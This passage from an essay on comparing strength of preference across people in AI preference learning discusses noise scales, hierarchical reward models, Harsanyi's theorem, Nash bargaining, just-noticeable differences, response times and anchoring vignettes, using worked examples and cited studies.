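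In the 40/60 example, the first term favours B, because B wins more single comparisons. The later terms favour A, because long runs of A are more common than long runs of B. People in the minority pick A ten times in a row 94% of the time, whereas people in the majority pick B ten times in a row only 28% of the time. But each later term is small, so the total favours B through the ninth term and A from the tenth. An analyst using this method would need ten answers from each person to rank the two options correctly, however many people took part.

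Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed from each person grows in proportion to ln(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the smallest difference in average utility that the analyst wants to detect. Their methods achieve this rate, and no method can do better. Halving *ε* therefore adds a fixed number of answers per person, though it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. To prove that fewer answers are not enough, they construct pairs of populations like the last two in the table, which produce the same data when each person gives at most *d* answers but have average utilities in opposite orders.

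The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from their own answers and then average the estimates. This needs far more repeats, and the number grows at least in proportion to 1/*ε*². With few answers per person, the estimates are biased, and adding more people doesn't remove the bias. One of the better methods asks each person a random number of times, usually once or twice, and gives extra weight to the terms that only the longer runs reach. In simulations with five options, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person per task, though a few people had to answer many times.

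Existing datasets rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one comparison. Developers could ask for repeats, but people may remember their earlier answers. If everyone repeated their first answer, 47% of users would pick A every time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that nobody wavers.

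Even if answers are independent, the theorem also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The methods recover the average of people's log-odds and divide it by *β*. Each person's log-odds measure their strength of preference divided by their own noise scale, so if noise differs between people, the result is an average of those ratios. In the 40/60 example, doubling both the majority's utilities and their noise leaves the probability of every sequence of answers unchanged. An analyst with a thousand answers from each user would still conclude that A is ahead by 0.8 noise units, although B would now have the higher average utility.

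This is still possible when utilities must lie between 0 and 1. If the maximum of 5 points is set to 1, the majority's preference for B is 0.4 before the doubling and 0.8 after it, and both are allowed. Only the assumption that everyone has the same *β* excludes the second case, and Aiyer and Shao build that assumption into their model before anybody makes a choice.

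## Must a model assume comparability to predict people, or only to decide for them?

Aiyer and Shao assumed that everyone's choices are equally noisy because they wanted to rank options by average utility. An analyst who only wants to predict what each person will choose doesn't need that assumption. Multiplying Carla's utilities and her noise scale by the same positive number didn't change her choice probabilities. We can do this for everyone, with a different number for each person, without changing anyone's choice probabilities.

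Predictions about groups, such as the share of people who will pick A or the chance that Carla and Dev both pick walking, don't change either, because an analyst computes them from the individual probabilities. This holds in any random utility model, not just the logistic one, because a person picks the option with the highest total of utility and noise, and multiplying all of that person's totals by the same positive number doesn't change which option that is.

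Two analysts could disagree completely about how the strengths of different people's preferences compare and still make identical forecasts about every resident of a town. Prediction therefore can't require a common unit of preference strength, because the forecasts would be the same without one.

### Learning about one person from everybody else

Researchers rarely have enough data to estimate each person's utilities separately. If Carla has chosen on three Saturdays and run each time, the best-fitting gap between her utilities for running and walking is infinite, which unrealistically implies that she is certain to run on the fourth. A hierarchical model avoids this by treating each person's utilities as a draw from a distribution across the population. It estimates the distribution and the individual utilities together, so other people's choices help estimate Carla's utilities when she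 has made only a few choices herself.

In simple cases the estimate for one person is a weighted average of what her own choices suggest and what is typical of the population. *PEBS* (2026), a paper about raters who use a 0-to-100 scale differently, gives the standard weight on the person's own data as

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where *τ*² is how much people really vary and *V* is the error variance of the estimate from this person's data alone. Say people's gaps between running and walking average 0 noise units and have a variance of 1. If Carla has run on 22 Saturdays out of 25, her own choices suggest a gap of 2, and *V* is about 0.38. The weight is 0.73, so the model puts her gap at about 1.4. After 88 runs in 100 Saturdays, the weight is 0.91 and the estimate is 1.8.

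Many recent systems apply the same idea to features of the options. They score each answer or image on several features, such as how brief or how formal it is, and assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of these scores. *FaST* (2025) keeps the feature scores fixed and learns only a user's weights, from the responses the user picks in a questionnaire. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. It assumes the deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread for everyone, which limits how far a few choices can move a user's weights from the shared part.

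Other models sort people into types. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type its own reward function and tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples of their choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that assigns each user to the cluster whose scores best explain their choices. With more clusters, each cluster's scores can fit its members better, but there is less data to estimate them.

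Results with simulated people are encouraging. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged several specialised models in proportions inferred from a user's choices. After 100 comparisons per simulated user, outputs from the personal merge beat those from an equal merge in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons on three tasks.

Results with real people can be much weaker. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted shared weights plus personal deviations to two datasets that record who made each choice. On the first, Community Alignment, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices, and their model predicted 67%. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage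 point, and the shared weights alone did just as well even for people whose choices were not used to fit them. Learning a new person's deviation from five comparisons made predictions slightly worse. The personal deviations gave no reliable benefit on the other dataset, PRISM, either.

The method can find personal differences when they are large. On artificial data in which users often wanted opposite things, preferences fitted to a user predicted that user's held-out choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than preferences fitted to another user. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They accept that differences between real people may be weaker, or that the model may represent them badly. The comparison with earlier work is also unsettled. LoRe, a 2025 method that uses shared features with personal weights,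 did worse than the existing reward model in their tests on Community Alignment. LoRe's published accuracies were higher, but Eldagla and colleagues say its developers told them a bug had affected those numbers.

### What the shared part assumes about strength

Each person's weights are in units of that person's own choice noise, so two people's weights on the same feature don't share a common unit. If Carla's weight on exercise is 2 and Dev's is 1, we can't conclude from this that she cares about exercise twice as much as he does. Tripling all of Carla's weights and her noise scale would raise her weight on exercise to 6 without changing the model's predictions.

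Some systems, including LoRe, require each person's weights to add up to 1. This fixes the size of the weights, which the choices alone don't determine. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 imply the same trade-offs as weights of 1.4 and 0.6, and a separate noise setting can compensate for the difference in size. The constraint is harmless as long as the system serves one person at a time. But under this constraint, comparing Carla's weights with Dev's as measures of how strongly each person cares assumes that both have the same total amount of concern to divide among the features.

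A hierarchical model can seem to show how strong someone's preference is. For example, a prior might give everyone a gap between running and walking of either 1 or 2 and a noise scale of either 0.5 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. If Carla's choices show that her gap is 4 times her noise scale, her gap must be 2 and her noise scale 0.5, since no other combination gives that ratio. But a second analyst could double all the numbers in Carla's prior, leave Dev's alone, and conclude that her gap is 4. The second analyst's model would predict exactly the same choices for Carla and for Dev as the original did.

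We can state the general point using Bayes' rule. If *r* stands for Carla's utility gaps divided by her noise scale *s*, then

$$p(s\mid r,\text{choices})=\frac{p(\text{choices}\mid r)\,p(s\mid r)}{p(\text{choices}\mid r)}=p(s\mid r)$$

The probability of a person's choices depends only on the ratios of preference strength to noise. Once we know Carla's ratios, anything more we believe about her noise or the strength of her preferences comes from the prior. Using the same prior for Carla and Dev gives them a common unit, but their choices can't confirm that the same prior is right for both.

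Models with personal reward functions usually use the same noise scale for everyone and treat all remaining differences as differences in preference. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models with one set of scores for everybody and a separate noise level for each rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also estimates a shared reward while letting noise vary. The same choices may fit either kind of model, as with the two groups of commuters.

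### Comparison with Davidson's interpreter

Davidson's interpreter presumes that a stranger values things much as she does, and revises this presumption when the stranger's behaviour suggests otherwise. These hierarchical models start from the population average and revise it in the same way. In the data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the presumption that strangers resemble everyone else was hard to improve on.

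Models and interpreters both rely on people being alike in structure. A model with shared features can learn about Carla from Dev's choices only if the same features matter to both and utilities lead to choices in the same way for both. Wrong assumptions about structure show up as wrong predictions. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so with a single feature it can't represent one person liking what another dislikes. On the artificial data, it was right only 51% of the time with one feature, while the model that allowed negative weights was right 89% of the time.

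Two people can be alike in structure without having preferences of comparable strength. After 100 Saturdays, 91% of the estimate of how much Carla prefers running, in noise units, comes from her own choices, so a wrong assumption about her tastes has little effect. But even a million Saturdays would not reduce the effect of a wrong assumption about how much one of her noise units is worth compared with one of Dev's.

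A model that stored only the ratios would be a working version of Rossi's neutral interpreter, and it would predict choices as well as any other. This gives Rossi some support, because it means that prediction doesn't require comparable strengths. Davidson could reply that understanding people takes more than predicting them, and that understanding does require comparable strengths. Personal reward models also start from language models trained on text that people wrote, so they don't have to work out what anyone means from behaviour alone.

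### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Deciding for several people by adding up their utilities is different, because multiplying one person's numbers can change which option has the largest total. Aouad and colleagues, who aim to maximise the expected sum of users' utilities, point out that the overall scale of that sum matters little. In their linear model, if everybody's utilities double, the developer can still reach the same set of AI systems by varying the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. Doubling only Carla's utilities would generally change that set.

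In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support adding up utilities without first comparing people. In the theorem, a planner ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. Greaves lists three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of the lotteries, and the planner's own, satisfy expected utility theory. The third is that if every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner must too, and must prefer it if it is also better for someone. Greaves states the theorem in terms of what is good for people, but Harsanyi and most commentators state it in terms of what people prefer.

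We can see roughly why the conditions lead to a sum. If two lotteries give Carla the same expected utility and also give Dev the same expected utility, the planner must be indifferent between them. So the planner's utility *W* depends only on the pair of expected utilities, *u_C* and *u_D*. A lottery that gives an even chance of two others has an expected utility halfway between theirs for Carla, for Dev and for the planner. The same goes for any other odds, and only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, behaves like this for every mixture:

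$$W=c+a_Cu_C+a_Du_D$$

The third condition makes both weights positive.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. With Carla and Dev's original numbers, a planner who gives both people a weight of 1 picks the walk, and one who gives Carla a weight of 3 picks the run. Both planners satisfy all three conditions. If we knew that a planner was indifferent between the two outings, we could infer that Carla's weight was 1.4 times Dev's, but the indifference would be the planner's own judgement about how to balance the two people.

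Multiplying each person's utilities by that person's weight hides the weights. The planner's ranking is then a plain sum, which makes the theorem look like a proof of utilitarianism. Greaves defends Harsanyi against another objection, that these utilities may not measure well-being, but accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Some later versions of the theorem add an anonymity condition to make the weights equal. Roughly, it requires that exchanging two people's utilities doesn't change how good the outcome is. But we can't say what it means to give Carla's utilities to Dev unless one point of utility already means the same for both.

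### Rules that need no common unit

Other rules give the same answer however we multiply each person's numbers. The Borda count does, because it uses only people's rankings. It scores running and walking equally for Carla and Dev. But suppose they could also jog. Carla ranks jogging just below running and above walking, and Dev ranks it just below running and above staying home. Running now gets 5 points and walking 4, because jogging comes between them in Carla's ranking but not in Dev's. The rule assumes that each place in a ranking counts equally, whoever's ranking it is.

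The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, uses more information. It compares each option with a fallback *d*, which is what happens if people don't agree, and picks the option with the largest product of gains:

$$\prod_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(d)\big)$$

If Carla and Dev stay home when they can't agree, the product of their gains over staying home is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for running and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for walking, so they walk. Tripling Carla's utilities triples both products, to 0.9 and 1.5, so they still walk. Adding a constant to all her utilities doesn't change her gains. If the pair can also use lotteries, the product is highest when they run with a probability of about 21% and otherwise walk, whatever unit we use for Carla's utilities.

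The Nash product compares proportional gains. Switching from running to walking halves Carla's gain over staying home but more than triples Dev's, so the rule selects walking. Because gains are measured from the fallback, changing the fallback can reverse the result. If Carla could stroll with a neighbour whenever she and Dev disagreed, and this was worth 0.4 to her, running would score 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and walking 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The rule would then select running, because Carla would have less to lose from disagreement.

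The rule also ignores differences in need that most people would want to count. Suppose the parent has one bottle of water to divide between the thirsty traveller and the curious one, and each values water in proportion to how much they get. If the thirsty traveller gets a share *q*, the product is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when each gets half. The answer would be the same however much more the thirsty traveller wanted the water, because wanting it more multiplies the product by the same factor for every split.

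Normalisation puts everyone's utilities on the same scale and then adds them. The zero–one rule divides each person's utilities by their range, the distance from worst to best. Another version divides by the standard deviation of the person's utilities across the options, so that everyone has the same variance. For running, walking and staying home, the standard deviations are about 0.41 for Carla and 0.42 for Dev. If they run instead of walking, Carla gains 1.2 standard deviations and Dev loses 1.7, so they walk.

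The two versions treat people with unusual tastes differently. If Carla loves one film out of ten, Dev loves five, and each is indifferent among the rest, equal ranges give her preference for the film she loves the same weight as his preference for each film he loves. Equal variances give hers about 1.7 times as much weight, because her utilities are less spread out before rescaling.

Both versions use the list of options to set people's units, so adding an option can change those units. The table shows the effect of adding the cold swim, which Dev dislikes and Carla ranks equal to staying home. It includes a form of the Nash product that uses each person's worst option as their fallback.

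| Rule | Run, walk or stay home | With the swim added | What counts equally for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | tie | tie | one place in a ranking |
| Nash product, fallback staying home | walk | walk | the same proportional gain over staying home |
| Nash product, fallback the worst option | walk | run | the same proportional gain over the worst option |
| Equal ranges | walk | run | the distance from worst to best |
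| Equal variances | walk | run | one standard deviation |

Each rule therefore replaces the missing comparison with a decision about what should count equally. People can defend such a decision as fair or convenient, but anyone who reads the normalised numbers as strengths of preference is claiming more than the rule provides.

### Rough comparisons

Another possibility is to compare people's strengths of preference only roughly. Amartya Sen, who proposed this in 1970, thought we could judge whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed everyone else's loss without needing a precise scale. Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Sen considered weighted sums whose exact weights are unknown but lie within certain limits. One option is better than another if its sum is higher for every permitted set of weights. If the answer depends on the weights,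 the method leaves the two options unranked.

Let *k* be how many points of Dev's utility are worth as much as one of Carla's. Walking has a higher sum than running as long as *k* is less than 1.4. Somebody who is confident that *k* is between 0.5 and 1.3 can recommend the walk without knowing *k* more precisely. If *k* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the method doesn't determine whether to recommend running or walking.

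Even then, it can do more than rule out options that are worse for everyone. Suppose the pair could also go cycling, worth 0.55 to Carla and 0.4 to Dev. Carla slightly prefers cycling to walking, and Dev slightly prefers it to running, so neither walking nor running is better than cycling for both of them. But walking has a higher sum than cycling unless *k* is more than 12, so cycling is ruled out.

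The same calculation applies to the 40/60 example, where the minority prefer answer A by 5 points and the majority prefer answer B by 2. A has the higher average utility unless a point of the majority's is worth more than 1.67 of the minority's. Anyone who could rule that out would know that pooled training favours the answer with lower average utility. Pivato thinks rough comparisons of well-being are enough to settle many questions of public policy, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the very poor or whether to pay for emergency medical care.

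Choices can't supply the limits, because Carla's and Dev's choices fit any positive value of *k*. Pivato argues that people can make at least some comparisons, since they routinely compare themselves with their past and possible future selves. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or get an education must judge how well off they would be with different desires and a different personality. He regards this as a comparison between psychologically different people.

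That makes wholesale scepticism less attractive, because it would mean doubting many judgements people make about their own lives. But Carla may remember how much she used to want things, and she has no such memory of wanting things as Dev. Pivato's examples are also about well-being, so we would need a further argument to apply them to strength of preference. Still, it is much easier to defend the claim that *k* is below 1.4 than that it is exactly 1.

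### Combining personal reward models

Park and colleagues (2024) show how an AI system can move from predicting people to deciding for them. They first use everyone's choices to learn shared features and each person's weights. Like the models above, their model uses the same formula for everyone to turn utilities into choices. It also assumes that everyone's rewards lie between the same two limits. At this stage, we could triple Carla's rewards and her noise scale, and widen her limits to match, without changing any prediction.

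Next, they combine the personal rewards *rᵢ* of *N* people into one:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

When *α* is 0, the formula becomes the plain average. As *α* becomes more negative, the result approaches the reward of whoever is worst off. This step assumes that rewards are comparable between people. The average treats a point of Carla's reward as equal to a point of Dev's, so what had been only a convention about noise now determines how much each person counts.

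Other values of *α* require even more. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that centring users' scores shifts their zero points but leaves choice probabilities the same. The plain average would still pick the same option, but a rule that favours the worst off might not. On the original numbers, the worse off of Carla and Dev gets 0.3 from running and 0.5 from walking, so the rule picks walking. If we subtract 10 from all of Carla's numbers, she is worse off either way, and the rule picks running because she prefers it. So the rule also needs comparable levels. For values of *α* between the average and the worst-off rule, the size of the common unit also matters, because doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect on the choice as doubling *α*.

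Park and colleagues also consider asking people for probabilities instead of choices, so somebody can say they favour A by 60% to 40%. Combining these answers still involves comparing the strength of people's preferences, even though nobody reports a utility. Suppose everyone in the 40/60 example reports their probability of picking A. The ordinary average is 46.9%, which favours B. If we take the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to add up to 1, A gets 69%. This method averages people's log-odds, so it gives A the same lead of 0.8 noise units as averaging their utilities, and it also treats everyone's noise units as equal.

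Rules that take account of reported strength can also give people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Park and colleagues, one person favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and everybody else favours the second by 80% to 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone reports for each answer, then scales the two to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets a third. If the person who favours it claims to do so by about 87% to 13%, it gets 60%, as that person wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect their reports have on others, so that honesty is in everyone's interest.

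Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal reward models as a jury. An AI system generates several answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. She chose it because language models often produce near-duplicates, which can affect the outcome under other rules, as jogging did for Carla and Dev. In tests with simulated people from different centuries, changing either the jurors or the voting rule could substantially change the result.

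Freedman fits the personal models with the same noise scale for everyone, but this assumption doesn't affect the jury's decision. Multiplying a juror's scores by any positive number doesn't change that juror's ranking, so no step compares how strong different jurors' preferences are. Jurors can't gain by exaggerating how much they care, though under many voting rules they can gain by misreporting their ranking. A jury that reflected the users in the 40/60 example would pick B by 60 votes to 40, even if the minority preferred A by 50 points instead of 5.

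## Can choice noise, response times, ratings or money supply a common unit?

A jury of reward models doesn't need a common unit, because it ignores preference strength. Anyone who wants to count strength needs a unit, and the obvious sources are how reliably people choose, how quickly they choose, how much they say they care, and how much they would pay. List's point about faces and heart rates applies to these measures too. Each is evidence of strength only if we posit a fixed link between the two, and some of these links are easier to believe or to test than others.

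### Just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference (jnd) is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, which in psychology experiments usually means judging it correctly 75% of the time. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using jnds to add up different people's pleasures: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

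Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that with this unit, choices alone are enough to compare people. They start from an example by Duncan Luce. Carla can't tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from one with a single grain, or one grain from two, and so on. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, she wouldn't care how sweet her coffee was, but she does. Luce therefore supposed that a person prefers one option only when the gap in utility exceeds a threshold *δ*:

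$$x\succ y\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x)-u(y)>\delta$$

This makes her choices more informative than a plain ranking. We can no longer simply square Carla's utilities, because the new numbers must keep the same number of threshold-sized steps between any two options. If her choices show that running is between four and five steps above walking, and walking is between one and two steps above staying home, we can tell without offering her any gambles that she prefers running to walking more strongly than she prefers walking to staying home.

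Choices still don't settle the size of a step because, as Argenziano and Gilboa point out, multiplying a person's utilities and threshold by the same number leaves their choices unchanged. They set everyone's threshold to 1 and defend this with an axiom they call Consistency, which concerns a planner who ranks ways of distributing goods and also has a threshold. If only Carla's share changes, the planner must prefer the change exactly when Carla does.

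Suppose Carla's share improves by one of her steps. The planner's utility must then rise by one of the planner's own steps. If it rose by more, the planner would react to some changes that Carla can't notice, and if it rose by less, the planner would miss some that she can. The same is true of Dev, whatever Carla has. So when two distributions differ by whole steps for each person, the planner compares them by adding up steps:

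$$u_0(x)=c+\sum_i\frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i(x_i)$$

Each person's jnd counts equally because the planner has a single threshold. A planner who thought that Carla's smallest noticeable gain mattered three times as much as Dev's would react to changes in Carla's share that Carla couldn't notice, which the axiom forbids. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that they need an assumption about how different people's jnds compare, and call theirs "one person, one jnd". This is a principle for deciding between people, like "one person, one vote". Someone could adopt it and still doubt that one jnd is the same strength of preference in Carla as in Dev.

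The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached the same sum in 1975 from a different axiom: society should prefer *x* to *y* if at least half of the people prefer *x* and nobody prefers *y*. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would let society take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Ng replies that anyone who adds up jnds has to approve such transfers, whichever axiom they started from. He also points out that Consistency is convincing only if people care only about their own share. If Dev resents Carla's good fortune, a change in her share affects him too.

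In the logistic model, a just-noticeable difference (jnd), the gap at which someone picks the better option 75% of the time, is ln 3, or about 1.1 noise units. Treating jnds as equal across people therefore means treating their noise scales as equal, and the results on pooled reward models rely on the same assumption. In the 40/60 example, the minority prefer answer A by about 4.6 jnds and the majority prefer B by 1.8, so A has the larger total.

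The rule often agrees with common sense. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver doesn't, so the rule gives the disabled driver the nearer space. But it also gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, shared between a connoisseur and somebody who can hardly tell them apart. The rule gives the connoisseur the exquisite bottle. They suggest that this seems unfair because the other person could learn to appreciate good wine. Giving that person some of it now might produce a larger total over a longer period.

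This reply doesn't cover cases where people notice small differences for reasons that have little to do with how much they care. Suppose Dev reliably picks the cheaper of two identical cans when the prices differ by a penny, and Carla doesn't bother unless they differ by ten pence. A pound then contains ten times as many just-noticeable differences for Dev as for Carla, but he may just be more careful. Similarly, if a bad night's sleep makes Carla's choices twice as noisy, the rule will count her preferences half as much that morning.

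Researchers could test this by tiring or hurrying people and checking whether other signs of how much they want things change along with their jnds. If only the jnds changed, a jnd wouldn't be a fixed amount of preference even within one person. We would then have less reason to treat it as the same amount across people.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. While Carla hesitates between running and walking, the evidence drifts towards the option she prefers at an average rate *v*, and noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. She chooses once the evidence in favour of either option reaches a threshold *a*. A stronger preference means a faster drift. The probability that she picks the option she prefers, and her mean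 decision time, are

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2va/s^2)},\qquad T=\frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The first formula is the logistic one again, with 2*va*/*s*² as the gap in noise units. The second adds information, because once we know *va*/*s*² from her choices, her mean time gives us *a*/*v*.

That still leaves three unknowns and two measurements. Tripling *v*, *a* and *s* multiplies *va*/*s*² by 9/9 and *a*/*v* by 3/3, so neither formula gives a different result. Suppose Carla and Dev each pick their favourite outing 88% of the time, and Carla takes 0.76 seconds on average while Dev takes 3.05. Setting Carla's drift, threshold and noise all to 1 fits her data, and each row of the table fits Dev's.

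| Held equal between Carla and Dev | Dev's drift | Dev's threshold | Dev's noise | Carla's drift compared with Dev's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | twice as fast |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | four times as fast |
| Drift | 1 | 4 | 2 | the same |

We could assume that people's minds are equally noisy or that people are equally cautious, but the two assumptions give different answers. Even if we knew all of Dev's numbers, to compare his preference with Carla's we would still have to assume that a given strength of preference produces the same drift in both of them.

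Response times are more useful within one person, because they can distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. In the 40/60 example, the minority would pick A nearly every time whether they preferred it by 5 points or by 50. But with the same noise and threshold, their decisions would take about a tenth as long at 50 points as at 5. In practice, the time people need to read the options and press a button would hide part of this difference.

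We can also use response times to test whether a person's noise is constant. Carla picked running over walking 88% of the time and walking over staying home 99% of the time. If her noise and threshold were the same in both choices, and the first took her three seconds on average, the second should take about 1.7 seconds. If it took a very different time, we would have reason to distrust the ratio of preference strengths that we inferred from her frequencies.

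### What times reveal without a model of the noise

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can reveal what somebody prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They do assume that people always choose faster when the gap between two options is larger at the moment of choice.

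Without response times or assumptions about noise, it is uncertain even which option a person prefers. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, somebody whose appetite for risk varies chooses repeatedly between a certain dollar and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. They take the dollar 60% of the time. But their preference for the lottery in their boldest moods is much stronger than their preference for the dollar in their most cautious ones, and the lottery's average utility is slightly higher than the dollar's.

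The test that they propose is easy to state in terms of deadlines. Let *p* be the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, and let *F* be the share of a person's choices of each option that they make within time *t*. The person prefers *x*, or is indifferent, if

$$(1-p)\,F_y(t)\le p\,F_x(t)\quad\text{for every }t$$

In other words, whatever deadline we set, the person has chosen *x* at least as often as *y* by then. In the lottery example neither option passes, because the fastest choices are all for the lottery but by the end the person has chosen the dollar more often. An analyst using the test would therefore suspend judgement instead of wrongly concluding that the person prefers the dollar.

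The example also compares utilities between moods. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give one dollar a utility of 1 in every mood, and the lottery comes out ahead by about 0.05. If we instead give $20 a utility of 1 in every mood, the person's choice in each mood stays the same, but the certain dollar comes out ahead by about 0.05. Response times can help decide between these scales only if choices with the same utility gap take equally long in every mood. So even within one person, response times supply a common unit only if we assume this equality.

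If we also assume that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two options that someone has never compared. Suppose Carla picks a run over a walk 88 times in 100, and a run over a swim 95 times in 100. With symmetric noise, the gap at the moment of choice is more than twice its average as often as it is below zero. Carla chose the walk 12 times, so the 12th-fastest of her 88 choices to run shows how long she takes when the gap is twice its average. For the swim, which she chose five times, we use the fifth-fastest choice to run. If that choice took one second and the one for the walk took two, the shorter time means that the average gap between running and swimming is larger, so she prefers walking to swimming. Comparing her average response times could give the wrong answer.

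None of this determines the size of Carla's unit. If we triple her utilities, we can still fit the same response times by assuming that she takes as long to choose when the gap is 3 as we previously assumed she took when it was 1, and likewise for other gaps.

*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the method to groups of people who each answer a survey question once. At every moment, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani take the share of a group that has chosen *x* so far and subtract the share that has chosen *y*. If this lead is always larger in group A than in group B, they conclude that group A prefers *x* more strongly on average. This conclusion requires strength of preference to be related to response speed in the same way in both groups. They accept that averaging over a group also requires units of utility that are comparable between people.

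In a representative British sample, the method contradicted significant results from choice frequencies alone for almost 40% of the questions. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that in several of these cases people gave the answer they thought was socially acceptable. But the survey compared younger people with older ones, and some groups may answer more slowly whatever their preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that other researchers adjust for age, or divide each person's response time by the time that person takes on a control question. This would correct for slow reading, but it wouldn't show that a younger and an older person who take the same time to choose have equally strong preferences.

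### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to train reward models with signs of preference strength such as response times. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to put larger gaps between the two answers' scores in faster comparisons. It also adds an artificial comparison with a gap of zero at the end of each ranking, so that the model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.

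ResponseRank compares response times only within small groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. Some people read faster than others, and some texts take longer to read, so four seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another. Because the method uses only the order of the times, it assumes that faster choices within each group indicate stronger preferences, but makes no assumption about how much stronger.

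With simulated raters, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be because raters also had to categorise and justify their preferences, which added to the recorded times. But using agreement among the four raters who judged each pair raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and let it match the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

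Agreement among raters is a poor sign of how strong their preferences are, though. Four raters may all prefer the answer without a spelling mistake but hardly care about the mistake. In the 40/60 example, raters would often disagree about A and B even though the minority care a great deal. Agreement can therefore improve predictions about people in general without showing who cares more.

Ranking each rater's times separately avoids assuming that a second means the same for Carla as for Dev. But ResponseRank then fits one set of scores to everybody, so the trained model doesn't give Carla and Dev separate preference strengths that could be compared. In the simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues also measured how closely the model's utility gaps correlated with the true ones. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change this correlation, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't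 determine the unit.

### Ratings and anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also ask people how much they care. A rating can distinguish a mild preference from a strong one after a single choice, even if the person always chooses the same option. But ratings depend on both the strength of the preference and how the person uses the scale. Carla might rate her preference for running 7 out of 10, while Dev rates his preference for walking 4 because he saves high numbers for matters of life and death.

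One person's ratings can also be noisy. MultiPref's raters said whether each preference was slight or clear. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each rater's comparisons by these answers instead of by response time, the benchmark score rose by only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use a scale. They describe imaginary people and ask respondents to rate them on the same scale they use to rate themselves. For example, one vignette might describe Paul, who quite fancies a run but would happily watch television, and another might describe Maria, who has looked forward to her run all week and goes out in heavy rain.

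| | Rating of Paul | Rating of Maria | Rating of own preference | Own position between Paul and Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 9 | 7 | halfway |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 4 | three-quarters of the way |

Carla's own rating is higher, but Dev puts himself closer to Maria. After the correction, his preference looks stronger.

The correction assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for themselves as for Paul and Maria, and that everyone understands the descriptions to mean the same strength of preference. The fractions in the last column also require the points on each person's scale to be evenly spaced, though a third vignette between Paul and Maria could settle the order without assuming even spacing.

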